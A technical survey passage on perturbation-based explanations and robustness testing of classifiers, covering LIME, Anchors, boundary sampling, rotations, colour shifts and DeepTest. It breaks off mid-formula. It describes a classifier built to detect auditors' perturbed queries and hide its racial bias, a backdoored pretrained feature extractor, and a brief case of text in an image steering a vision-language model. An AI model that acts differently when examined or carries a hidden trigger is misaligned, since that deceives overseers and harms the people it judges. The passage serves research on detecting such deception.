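*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) describes precision as a robustness probability. The paper looks for a stricter rule, a set of words such that no allowed change to the remaining words alters the prediction, which gives a precision of exactly 100%. An ordinary anchor with a precision of 95% may still have adversarial examples among the neighbours it covers.

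### How the choice of neighbours changes the explanation

LIME and Anchors describe the classifier's behaviour on the copies they draw, so a different sampling rule can give a different explanation of the same prediction. For example, a bank's classifier might approve a loan if the applicant earns at least 30,000 and has savings of at least 10,000. An applicant earns 33,000 and has 20,000 saved. If we vary both amounts by up to 2,000, the classifier approves every copy. If it returns only labels, they are all the same, and LIME's surrogate model gives both features a coefficient of zero. With changes of up to 5,000, the classifier rejects some copies, always because of income, so the surrogate attributes the decision to income alone. With changes of up to 20,000, copies fail on both conditions, and the surrogate blends two separate parts of the decision boundary.

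*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) describes two further problems with making copies by deleting words. The copies are often ungrammatical, so the classifier's outputs on them may not represent its behaviour on real sentences. A short text also yields few distinct copies.

Anchors avoids fragments by replacing words instead of deleting them. It draws substitutes with the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. For photographs, it keeps the patches in the rule and fills the rest with another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues show images of dogs under water, in the sky and with human bodies, all of which the classifier still labelled "beagle" with over 90% confidence. They call these images bizarre and list realistic perturbations as an open problem. *GANchors* (2019) uses a generative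 model to make image neighbours that are closer to the training data.

An explainer's software can generate different neighbours from the published method without users noticing. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) found that the official text version of Anchors draws its perturbations differently from the method in the Anchors paper. By default, it also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, since coverage can take a lot of computation.

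### Sampling at the boundary instead of around the input

One fix is to find the nearest part of the decision boundary first and sample the perturbed copies there. In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) start with the training examples closest to the input among those the classifier puts in the other class. They repeatedly halve the line from the input to each example to find where it crosses the boundary, and keep the crossing closest to the input. They then sample points on both sides of the boundary there and fit a linear surrogate to the classifier's labels. The search covers only lines to training examples, so it may miss a closer part of the boundary.

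For images, the search runs in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that turns a picture into a short list of numbers and back, because pixel distances are a poor measure of how similar two photographs are in content. The explanation uses attributes that a person has labelled, such as "smiling" or "blurry", which can express causes that no set of patches would show.

They tested this on artificial pictures of flowers whose true classes follow two known linear rules. Over 50 pictures, the coefficients had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the nearer rule, where 1 is a perfect match. A version of LIME that used the same attributes scored 0.57. The boundary was 0.6 away in the direction of the new explanation, compared with 1.0 for LIME. On 30 photographs of celebrities, the distances were almost equal, at 2.0 and 2.1.

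The autoencoder is a weak point because compression and rebuilding alone changed the predicted class of about one flower picture in ten. Vlassopoulos and colleagues left those pictures out of the comparison.

Cai and colleagues also generate text neighbours with an autoencoder. They start with the real texts closest to the original among those the classifier puts in the opposite class. They generate texts between pairs of these, which adds variety. Then they generate texts between the original and each new text that is still in the opposite class, which brings the sample closer to the boundary. The closest opposite-class texts become the starting points for the next round. They train the surrogate on equal numbers of the nearest texts from each class.

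For "the desserts were very bland", one resulting neighbour was "the desserts were very good". The classifier labelled another, "the sausage were very good", as negative. "Sausage" was rare in the training reviews and more than four times as common in negative ones as in positive ones, so the classifier had apparently learned to treat it as a sign of a negative review. Deleting words from the original sentence could not have revealed this, because "sausage" does not appear in it.

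Cai and colleagues tested the method, XPROA, on two classifiers for each of two collections of short reviews. They edited each text according to its explanation and measured the fall in the classifier's confidence. The average fall was between 0.50 and 0.83 for XPROA and between 0.20 and 0.51 for LIME. Part of the gap comes from the test, since the edits for XPROA could insert new words, while those for LIME could only mask or repeat existing ones. XPROA took 4 to 17 seconds per explanation, while LIME took about a tenth of a second or less.

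XPROA was also less stable than LIME. Across similar sentences built around the same adjective and noun, the adjective's weight typically varied by 0.15, compared with 0.11 for LIME. A second version, XPROB, edits real reviews using word frequencies instead of a neural generator. It reduced the variation to 0.08 and took about a second, though some of its sentences were ungrammatical.

The most recent of these methods uses adversarial attacks to produce the training points for the surrogate. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, work with tables of data, such as credit records, after rescaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1:

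1. Draw 150 neighbours by adding Gaussian noise to the record, and shorten any change longer than 0.2. With six or more features the noise is almost always longer than that, so nearly every neighbour lies exactly 0.2 from the original.
2. From each neighbour, run an attack that looks for the smallest change to a different class.
3. From the result, run a second attack back to the neighbour's class. The two attacked points now lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary.
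4. Fit a linear classifier to the 150 pairs.

The attack can be the single gradient-sign step, PGD or the black-box HopSkipJumpAttack, all described in the previous section. The search starts from randomly sampled points and ensures that the surrogate is fitted to equal numbers of examples from both classes, even if the original input lies far from the boundary.

Khadka and colleagues compared ABLE with LIME and three of LIME's successors on 18 networks, three for each of six data sets. ABLE's average R² was 0.91 with PGD and 0.83 with HopSkipJumpAttack, compared with 0.50 for LIME and 0.61 for the best of the successors. The most extreme case was a network that classifies forest cover, where ABLE with PGD reached 0.97 and LIME reached 0.03.

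However, they scored each method on its own kind of neighbours. ABLE only had to match the network within 0.2 of the original, where a smooth function is nearly linear, so the R² values don't measure success at the same task. Widening ABLE's radius to 1.0 lowered its average only from 0.91 to 0.89, which suggests that the small radius doesn't fully explain its high score. Vlassopoulos and colleagues faced the same problem and chose not to compare such scores across methods, using distances and known rules instead.

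Khadka and colleagues measured stability by perturbing each record slightly and computing the overlap between the five most important features before and after, where 1 means identical lists. The single-step version of ABLE averaged 0.93, compared with 0.88 for LIME. GLIME, a successor of LIME that changes only the sampling, reached 0.90, about the same as ABLE with HopSkipJumpAttack. ABLE with PGD took between 1.4 and 3.8 seconds per explanation, while LIME took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

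### Hiding a bias from the explanation

All these methods assume that the classifier treats artificial copies as it treats real inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that break this assumption on purpose. They imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier but must let a regulator query it. The company combines three models:

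- a biased classifier f, which in one test used nothing but a defendant's race;
- a harmless classifier ψ, which used an invented feature unrelated to race;
- a detector that tells real records from perturbed ones.

The combined classifier returns f(x) if the detector classifies x as a real record and ψ(x) otherwise. Real people therefore get the biased decisions of f, while an explanation method that queries the classifier with perturbed records mostly gets the harmless decisions of ψ.

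Slack and colleagues built the detector by perturbing real records and training a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to tell the originals from the perturbed copies. The neighbours LIME usually generates for tabular data are easy to detect, because adding Gaussian noise to every column turns a yes-or-no entry into a fraction, which no real record has in that column.

They also attacked SHAP, a related method that replaces random subsets of the features with typical values and uses a rule from game theory to divide the score among the features. The tests covered 6,172 defendants in COMPAS (a data set on predicted reoffending), 1,994 US communities in a crime data set, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased classifier used race in the first two data sets and gender in the third.

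| Result on held-out records | COMPAS | Communities and crime | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME ranks the harmless feature first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP no longer ranks the sensitive feature first | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Combined classifier agrees with f, version built against LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Combined classifier agrees with f, version built against SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

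The rankings are for a ψ that uses a single harmless feature. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the invented feature took on the weight that race had lost. The company lost more of the bias it wanted to keep in the attack on SHAP, because the detector mistook some real records for artificial ones.

Changing the width of LIME's weighting or its distance measure didn't make LIME harder to fool. The attack's success depended on the accuracy of its detector, which Slack and colleagues varied using the F1 score, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. LIME became very vulnerable once the score exceeded about 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid the bias completely. A classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a regulator who uses several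 kinds of neighbours has a better chance of catching such a classifier.

A classifier's outputs on neighbours are therefore evidence about its behaviour on real inputs only where it treats the two alike. It may treat them differently even when no one intends to deceive. For example, a network trained on no photographs with grey patches still returns a score for one, and that score may reflect the patches more than the content they cover.

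*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack, using the COMPAS results of Slack and colleagues as its reference. A more general defence is to make neighbours that a detector can't distinguish from real data. The texts generated by Cai and colleagues are a step towards this, although they did not design them as a defence. The sampling that Anchors uses for tables is another step. It keeps the columns named in the rule and copies all the others together from one real record, so a detector could recognise the copy only by the combination of kept and copied values.

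A regulator can also check the classifier's decisions on real records. The classifier that Slack and colleagues built for COMPAS labels every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else, so a table of its decisions by race would reveal the bias. A milder bias would be harder to find this way, because the groups also differ in age, criminal record and other features that a classifier might legitimately use.

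## Rotations, shifts and weather as neighbours, from 2017

From 2017 researchers increasingly built neighbours from everyday changes, such as a tilted camera, an off-centre object or a wet road, whereas greyed-out patches and deleted words are rare outside experiments. Most of these everyday changes have only a few parameters, so a tester can search them far more thoroughly than pixel noise. The tester also usually has better reason to believe that the true class has stayed the same.

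### Why a small shift is a large change in pixels

If a white vertical line, one pixel wide, runs the full height of a black picture of 32 by 32 pixels, moving it one pixel to the right turns 32 pixels black and 32 white. Each pixel has three colour values, so the change has an L2 length of √192, or about 13.9. Its L∞ length is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times the limit of 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used for photographs. Moving the line ten pixels gives the same two lengths, so neither shows how far the line moved. Photographs have softer edges and change less, but their pixel values still change a lot wherever a sharp edge moves.

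Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, therefore defined neighbours by an angle θ and a shift (δu, δv). The pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the picture, moves to

u′ = u · cos θ − v · sin θ + δu
v′ = u · sin θ + v · cos θ + δv

The new positions rarely fall on whole pixels, so the software has to interpolate. It usually works backwards, computing where in the original each new pixel came from. For a rotation of 20 degrees, the new pixel at (10, 0) comes from (9.40, −3.42), which lies between four original pixels. Bilinear interpolation averages the four, giving more weight to the nearer ones. The weights are 0.35 for (9, −3), 0.25 for (9, −4), 0.23 for (10, −3) and 0.17 for (10, −4). This averaging blurs the picture a little, so a rotated neighbour differs from the original in sharpness as well as angle. Rotation also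 leaves the corners empty, and Engstrom and colleagues filled them with black.

### Trying every rotation

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of about 10% of the picture's width or height, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. They tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which gives 775 copies of each picture. A similar grid over pixel values would be too large to test. Even with two allowed values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, the number of combinations has 925 digits.

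They compared this grid with random draws and with a gradient search. Because interpolation is smooth, the tester can compute how the loss changes with the angle and the shifts, then adjust them over 200 steps to increase the loss. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

| Copies tested | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unchanged picture | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
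| One random copy | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| The worst of ten random copies | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| The copy found by gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| The worst copy on the grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search lowered accuracy about as much as a single randomly rotated and shifted copy, and trying ten random copies lowered it much more. The opposite is true of pixel changes, where random noise is nearly harmless and gradient search finds failures at once. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks where gradient search gets stuck. On MNIST they also found large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. With only three parameters to adjust, the search has few ways around these peaks and flat regions.

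The failures are concentrated in some pictures. If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same 39% chance of failing when randomly transformed, only 0.7% would have no failures in ten independent draws, but 20.1% had none. On ImageNet the gap is wider, with 1% expected and 47.8% observed. The average failure rate over a test set therefore gives little information about any one picture.

For a single picture, the angles that cause an error are scattered, with correctly classified angles between them, so a tester who halves the gap between two angles can still miss a narrow band of failures. The grid's angles are 2 degrees apart, and on ImageNet its shifts are 12 pixels apart, so the true worst case may be lower than the last row of the table. Only a mathematical certificate, of the kind researchers developed for transformations from 2019, covers the transformed copies between grid points.

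A rotation can push part of an object out of the frame, which might have explained the errors. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by adding a black border to each picture so that nothing was cut off. Accuracy on the worst copy of each picture in the grid was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Training against pixel changes didn't help much. On MNIST, training on L∞ adversarial examples lowered accuracy on the grid from 26.0% to 1.2%, while on CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy from 2.8% to 6.0%. When Engstrom and colleagues combined rotations with pixel attacks, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, so the two weaknesses seem to be largely separate.

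Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised grid accuracy to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet, where accuracy on unchanged pictures also fell by ten points. Drawing ten random copies of each training picture and training on the one with the highest loss worked better, reaching 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet, but it took about six times the usual computation. Adding a majority vote over several random copies of each test picture gave the best results: 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

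### Changing the colours

Changing an image's colours is another transformation with very few parameters. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, described each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue components). They shifted the hue of all pixels by one amount and the saturation by another, and left the value unchanged. The shapes stay in place while the colours change, so a green frog may turn purple.

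Hosseini and Poovendran search by random trials, each of which draws a hue shift from the full range and a saturation shift from a range that starts at zero and widens with every trial, so the search tries small saturation changes first. It stops at the first misclassified copy, or after 1,000 trials. The attack cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. More than 14% of the pictures were misclassified on the first trial, which changes only the hue. They could also choose the wrong class, and succeeded for about three of the nine wrong classes per picture on average.

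The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues did little better, with its accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. A network that Hosseini and Poovendran trained on colour-shifted pictures kept an accuracy of 69.1%, though they expected it to remain vulnerable to other kinds of semantic change.

Whether the shift preserves the label depends on the classes. Hosseini and Poovendran relied on a finding from psychology that people name objects by shape more than by colour. That assumption suits CIFAR-10's ten classes, such as ship, truck and horse, but would fail for ripe and unripe tomatoes or for many species of bird. Keeping value fixed also doesn't fully preserve light and dark, since pure yellow and pure blue have the same value but the blue looks much darker.

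Later attacks use more carefully chosen colours. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), cAdv recolours a picture with a network trained to do so, and ColorFool treats sky, water, plants and people separately because viewers notice odd colours there. Researchers have also begun to evaluate such attacks with human viewers. For *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for these evaluations, they recruited participants online, screened them for colour blindness and included Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift among the attacks.

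### Steering in the rain

A network that steers a car outputs an angle, not a class. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) therefore used a rule about pairs of inputs: the steering angle should barely change if it starts to rain. This is metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for programs whose correct output is hard to specify. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sum of a and b can still check that an addition program's output for (a, b) equals the sum of its outputs for (a, 0) and (b, 0). According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), such a rule lets DeepTest find errors without running several networks or labelling the new images by hand.

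Requiring identical angles would be too strict, because a driver can safely steer a little more or less. If h is the human driver's angle for the original image and s is the network's angle for the altered one, Tian and colleagues accept s when

(h − s)² ≤ λ · MSE

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and the tester sets λ. The angles are scaled so that 1 stands for 25 degrees. One of the networks, Chauffeur, had an MSE of 0.06. Taken literally, the rule with λ = 5 then allows a difference of √0.3, or nearly 14 degrees, so an image breaks it only when the network makes a serious error.

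DeepTest tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition run by Udacity, an online school. It added rain and fog with photo-editing filters, and also applied blurring, brightness changes and geometric changes. One search combined transformations to activate as many of the network's units as possible, on the theory that tests should exercise all parts of a program. With the error tolerance λ set to 5, DeepTest counted 6,339 errors, including 4,448 from fog and 741 from rain. The networks had different weaknesses. Rambo, which had placed second, accounted for 4,112 of the fog errors but only 27 of the rain errors, while Chauffeur accounted for 650 of the rain errors.

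The counts depend heavily on λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 cut the rain errors from 6,133 to 63, but the fog errors only from 9,018 to 2,801. So most of the rain errors were small deviations, but many of the fog errors were large. Tian and colleagues checked the errors reported at λ = 5 and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms in which the car would have steered safely.

The rule fails for large rotations, because tilting the whole scene by 30 degrees may also change the correct steering angle. For single transformations, Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors only if the transformation left the network's average error close to its original level. This filter removes transformations that change the correct angle, but also harmless ones that the network consistently handles badly. They didn't apply it to rain and fog, because they assumed that weather shouldn't change the angle.

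Tian and colleagues added two thirds of the rainy and foggy images to the training data of the third network, Epoch. This lowered its error on the remaining third from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The same filters produced both sets, so the gain may not carry over to real weather. They concede that real raindrops and sunlight vary in ways their filters don't reproduce. *DeepRoad* (2018) replaced the filters with a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic images, to create more convincing weather.

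### Finding the fragile pictures

The results of Engstrom and colleagues imply that some pictures are much more fragile than others. To identify them, Zhong and colleagues drew random neighbours of each picture within the same limits and computed its neighbour accuracy, the share of the original and its neighbours that the network classifies correctly. If the network gets the original and four of five neighbours right, the neighbour accuracy is 5/6, or 83.3%. They call a picture weak if its neighbour accuracy is below a cutoff, either 0.75 or 0.50, and strong if it is above.

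They studied three network designs, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, on SVHN's photographs of house numbers and on Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing. Accuracy was between 89% and 95% on unchanged pictures and between 61% and about 81% on the transformed copies. On CIFAR-10, 42% of the test pictures were weak at the cutoff of 0.75, and 20% were weak at 0.50. Much of this fragility seems to come from the pictures themselves, since neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two of the networks for 60% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 81% of the SVHN ones.

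#### Where the weak pictures lie

Zhong and colleagues looked at the output of each network's second-to-last layer, which describes a picture by a list of learned features. In this space they computed a centre for each class and then, for each picture, the ratio

r = (distance to the centre of its own class) / (distance to the nearest other centre)

A picture with r near 0 is near the centre of its class, and one with r = 1 is equally far from two class centres. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average r was 0.80 for weak pictures and 0.56 for strong ones, and the difference was medium to very large in nearly every other combination they tried. They conclude that weak pictures tend to lie near decision boundaries. But r is only a stand-in for the distance to the boundary. Pictures that the network gets wrong from the start also tend to have low neighbour accuracy and a high r, so these pictures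 probably account for part of the difference.

The neighbours of weak pictures also spread over more classes. In an example by Zhong and colleagues, the Simpson index falls from 0.52 when five pictures split three to two between two classes to 0.36 when they split two, two and one among three. The fragile bird picture described earlier had a neighbour accuracy of 0.49 and an index of 0.36. Over all pictures with at least one error, the rank correlation between neighbour accuracy and the index was 0.85 or higher in every combination. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of the index, which can't be low when nearly all the neighbours fall in one class.

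#### Two detectors

Zhong and colleagues built two detectors to warn a user that a picture is weak, even if the network classifies it correctly. DeepRobust-W, the white-box detector, is a small network that reads the second-to-last layer. It learns from training pictures already marked weak or strong using 50 neighbours each, and it needs no neighbours at run time. DeepRobust-B, the black-box detector, draws 15 neighbours of the new picture, computes the Simpson index of the classifier's predictions and reports the picture as weak if the index is below a threshold. The table gives their F1 scores.

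| Detector | Average F1, cutoff 0.75 | Best F1, cutoff 0.75 | Average F1, cutoff 0.50 | Best F1, cutoff 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRobust-W, image classes | 76.9% | 91.4% | 61.1% | 79.1% |
| DeepRobust-B, image classes | 96.5% | 99.1% | 72.9% | 85.7% |
| DeepRobust-W, steering angles | 58.2% | 78.9% | 47.9% | 68.2% |

The best scores at the 0.75 cutoff come from Fashion-MNIST, where most of the pictures were weak. In the case that scored 99.1%, marking the same number of pictures at random would have scored 71%, so the averages are a better guide. Another obvious detector, which reports a picture as weak when the classifier's confidence is low, scored between 10% and 44% at the same cutoff. It missed the many pictures that the classifier gets right with high confidence even though their neighbours fail.

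The black-box detector's task is easier than its score suggests, because it samples the same kind of neighbours that define a weak picture. With 15 answers, it comes close to measuring neighbour accuracy directly, but it does not have the true class. If 60% of the neighbours are labelled "bird" and 40% "airplane", the index is 0.52 whichever label is correct, but the neighbour accuracy is 0.60 if the picture shows a bird and 0.40 if it shows an airplane. This probably explains much of the drop at the cutoff of 0.50. A bird that the classifier labels "airplane" at every angle has an index of 1, so the detector classes it as strong. Zhong and colleagues left confidence intervals for neighbour accuracy to future work, and bounds on failure rates can supply them.

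In the steering experiments, each image had an equal mix of rainy and foggy neighbours, and the tolerance rule from DeepTest was applied with λ = 3. Only the white-box detector works here, because continuous angles almost never repeat exactly, so the Simpson index would be equally low for every image. The detector did best on Epoch, scoring 78.9%, where random marking would have scored 58.6%. On the other two networks it scored 41.7% and 54.1%, compared with less than 20% for random marking.

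### Shifts and rotations in newer models

Most of the networks above are small by present standards, but larger training sets have not removed the problem. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that one fixed, imperceptible change altered the answers of standard ImageNet networks about 30% of the time. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested models trained on far more data, including a version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images. A shift of one pixel significantly changed that CLIP model's internal description of about 40% of the test pictures.

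Some classifier designs guarantee the same answer when an image is shifted so that pixels leaving one side reappear on the other. When a real camera moves, new pixels come into view instead, and Shifman and Weiss could still fool these designs with a realistic one-pixel shift 11% of the time. Their own method reduced the rate for state-of-the-art models to below 5% but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

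Vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, act as classifiers when the question is multiple-choice or yes-or-no. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels and rotated them by 30 degrees in each direction. One model correctly answered that a picture showed two monarch butterflies, but answered that it did not when the picture was shifted two pixels to the left. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran a similar test on a newer but small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the share of altered copies that changed the answer, and the second is the share of pictures with at least one such copy.

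| Model | Tested by | Shifts | Rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 4% / 11% | 7% / 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 6% / 17% | 8% / 17% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 8% / 19% | 8% / 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 7% / 17% | 8% / 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Wani and colleagues | 6% / 17% | 12% / 17% |

These rates are far smaller than the drop in accuracy that Engstrom and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, but neither group searched 775 combinations of angle and shift. The second numbers come from only a handful of copies per picture, so they are closer to the worst-of-ten row than to the grid. Some changed answers are also legitimate, since the answer to a question such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" may change once the picture is tilted. Both groups report higher totals, with more than a third of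 pictures affected for most models, but those totals include text written across the picture, such as an instruction to answer "No", which is closer to a hidden command than to a semantic neighbour.

In tests by Wani and colleagues, shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones, but also turned 618 wrong answers into correct ones. The fall in accuracy, the measure Engstrom and colleagues reported, would hide most of these changes because the two kinds largely cancel out. Wani and colleagues also found that larger models were more accurate but no more stable.

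Rosenfeld and colleagues used the instability much as Zhong and colleagues did, to help predict whether a model's answer was right. Models were consistently more likely to be right about pictures on which their answer never changed. The stability of small open models also helped predict which questions a much larger closed model would get right, which fits the earlier finding that the same pictures are fragile for different networks.

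Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested the strongest models in these comparisons, but on a different task. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, they showed a model two images and asked whether rotating one could produce the other. GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time on photographs rotated by quarter turns and 92.3% on sketches, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.7% and 86.5%. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, both fell to about 76%, where guessing gives 50%. Most of Gemini's errors on the characters were failures to match a character with its rotated copy. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise what a photograph shows and infer the match from that, with little grasp of the geometry. Such a model could keep its label for a rotated dog and still fail on an unfamiliar shape, so stability measured on photographs of everyday objects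 may not extend to other images.

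## Noise placed outside the important parts: the model-reuse attack of 2018

A rotation moves nearly every pixel of a photograph, and ordinary Gaussian noise disturbs all pixels equally. If we knew which pixels a classifier relies on, we could leave those alone and add much heavier noise to the rest without changing the prediction. In 2017 researchers began to compute this division automatically to explain predictions, and a year later another group used it to build an attack.

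### Masks that find the important parts

A mask m gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found masks by gradient descent. They tried three ways of removing a pixel: replacing it with an average colour, replacing it with Gaussian noise, and blurring it. If f_c is the classifier's score for class c and Φ(x; m) is the masked picture, their two searches are

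deletion: minimise λ · ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m))
preservation: minimise λ · ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x; m))

Here ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the weights. The deletion search looks for the smallest area whose removal sharply lowers the score, and the preservation search looks for the smallest area that is enough to keep it. λ sets how much score is traded for a smaller area.

Unlike LIME, which removes fixed patches, a learned mask can take any shape. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the deletion mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon by hand also lowered the score for that class more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi suspect that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars.

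A mask with this much freedom can also exploit the network's weaknesses. In one picture, the search should have removed a pole but instead drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky, in effect an adversarial example, which lowered the score just as well. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi computed a coarse mask of 28 by 28 weights and enlarged it, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring weights, and randomly shifted the picture by a few pixels at each step. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares many methods of this kind, calls these tricks key to visually compelling explanations.

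Masks can also help detect adversarial examples. Fong and Vedaldi trained a network to tell the masks of adversarial pictures from those of clean ones, and it was right 93.6% of the time. Applying the mask to an adversarial picture restored the original prediction in 40.6% of 5,000 cases. All the adversarial pictures came from one type of attack with one limit, so the detector might do worse against others.

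λ is hard to choose. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids the choice by fixing the mask's area and searching for the highest-scoring mask of that size.

### Generating neighbours for an attack

Many image classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a much smaller classifier assigns the list to a class. Training a good extractor takes a lot of data, so developers often download one and train only the smaller part from scratch. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues found that 2,220 of the 16,167 machine learning projects active on GitHub in 2016 used at least one of five popular pretrained networks.

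The attacker publishes a tampered feature extractor that makes the finished system misread one chosen input, the trigger, such as one patient's skin photograph. The attacker doesn't know the developer's data or the classifier the developer will add. In the main version of the attack, the attacker has only the trigger and one example of the class they want the system to report.

The attack begins with a step called "generating semantic neighbors". The picture that reaches the system may be slightly noisier than the attacker's copy, so the attacker uses the neighbours to make the error extend to nearby copies. The neighbours also help the attacker find out which features the extractor relies on when it processes the picture.

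Ji and colleagues produce each neighbour with this formula:

ψ(x; m)[i] = m[i] · x[i] + (1 − m[i]) · η

Here i is the position of a pixel value, and η is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each position. This is the noise option of Fong and Vedaldi. The table applies it to three invented pixels with σ = 0.1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
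| Original value | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Mask | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First noise draw | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| First neighbour | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Second noise draw | −0.10 | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| Second neighbour | 0.90 | 0.33 | −0.07 |

The first pixel never changes. A weight of 0 replaces the third pixel with noise, so its original value of 0.20 has no effect on either neighbour. Adding the noise to that value instead would have given 0.32 and 0.13. The second pixel gets some noise and also fades to an average of 0.30.

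Over many neighbours, a pixel has an average of m · x and a standard deviation of (1 − m) · σ. If 0 is black, the parts with low weights therefore turn into dark speckle, and some values fall below 0, which no real picture contains. If the software first subtracts the average colour, these parts shift towards that colour instead.

### Choosing the mask

Ji and colleagues choose the mask that maximises

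p_c(ψ(x; m)) − α · ‖m‖₁

where c is the class that the original network gives the unchanged picture and p_c is the probability it assigns to that class. This is the preservation search with its sign flipped. In the table, the probabilities for four possible masks are invented.

| Mask | Probability of class c | Value with α = 0.1 | Value with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
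| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.905 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The choice of α determines how much of the picture the mask keeps. With α = 0.1, the best of the four masks keeps only the first pixel. With α = 0.01, the best mask keeps every pixel, so every neighbour is identical to the original.

The paper's text describes the second term as encouraging most of the mask to be close to 1, but the formula subtracts the sum of the weights, which pushes them towards 0. The same sentence describes the goal as retaining the minimum number of features, which fits the formula, so "close to 1" is probably a mistake. If the term did favour weights near 1, the mask (1, 1, 1) would be optimal in the example for any positive α, and the neighbours would contain no noise.

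The formula also doesn't specify how to deal with the randomness of p_c, which changes with every noise draw. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, use the same mixture of picture and noise for explanations but write the average into the objective:

D(m) = E[½ · (f(x) − f(ψ(x; m)))²]

E is the average over the noise. D equals half the squared gap between the original score and the average score, plus half the variance of the scores. For example, if the original scores 0.9 and its neighbours score 0.9 or 0.7 equally often, the neighbours' scores have an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.01, so D = 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. A mask gets a high D if the noise lowers the score on average or makes it erratic. Macdonald and colleagues minimise D plus a penalty on mask size. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021)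 describes a version that instead fixes the number of features to keep.

Macdonald and colleagues also proved that the smallest sufficient set of pixels is computationally hard to find. Keeping every pixel always works, and for inputs made of zeros and ones, no fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially better approximation in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Gradient descent may still find a useful mask, but it can't guarantee that the parts it leaves out are all the unimportant ones.

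### Features that hardly vary

The attacker runs the feature extractor on the neighbours and gives each feature i a score:

sᵢ = μᵢ / σᵢ

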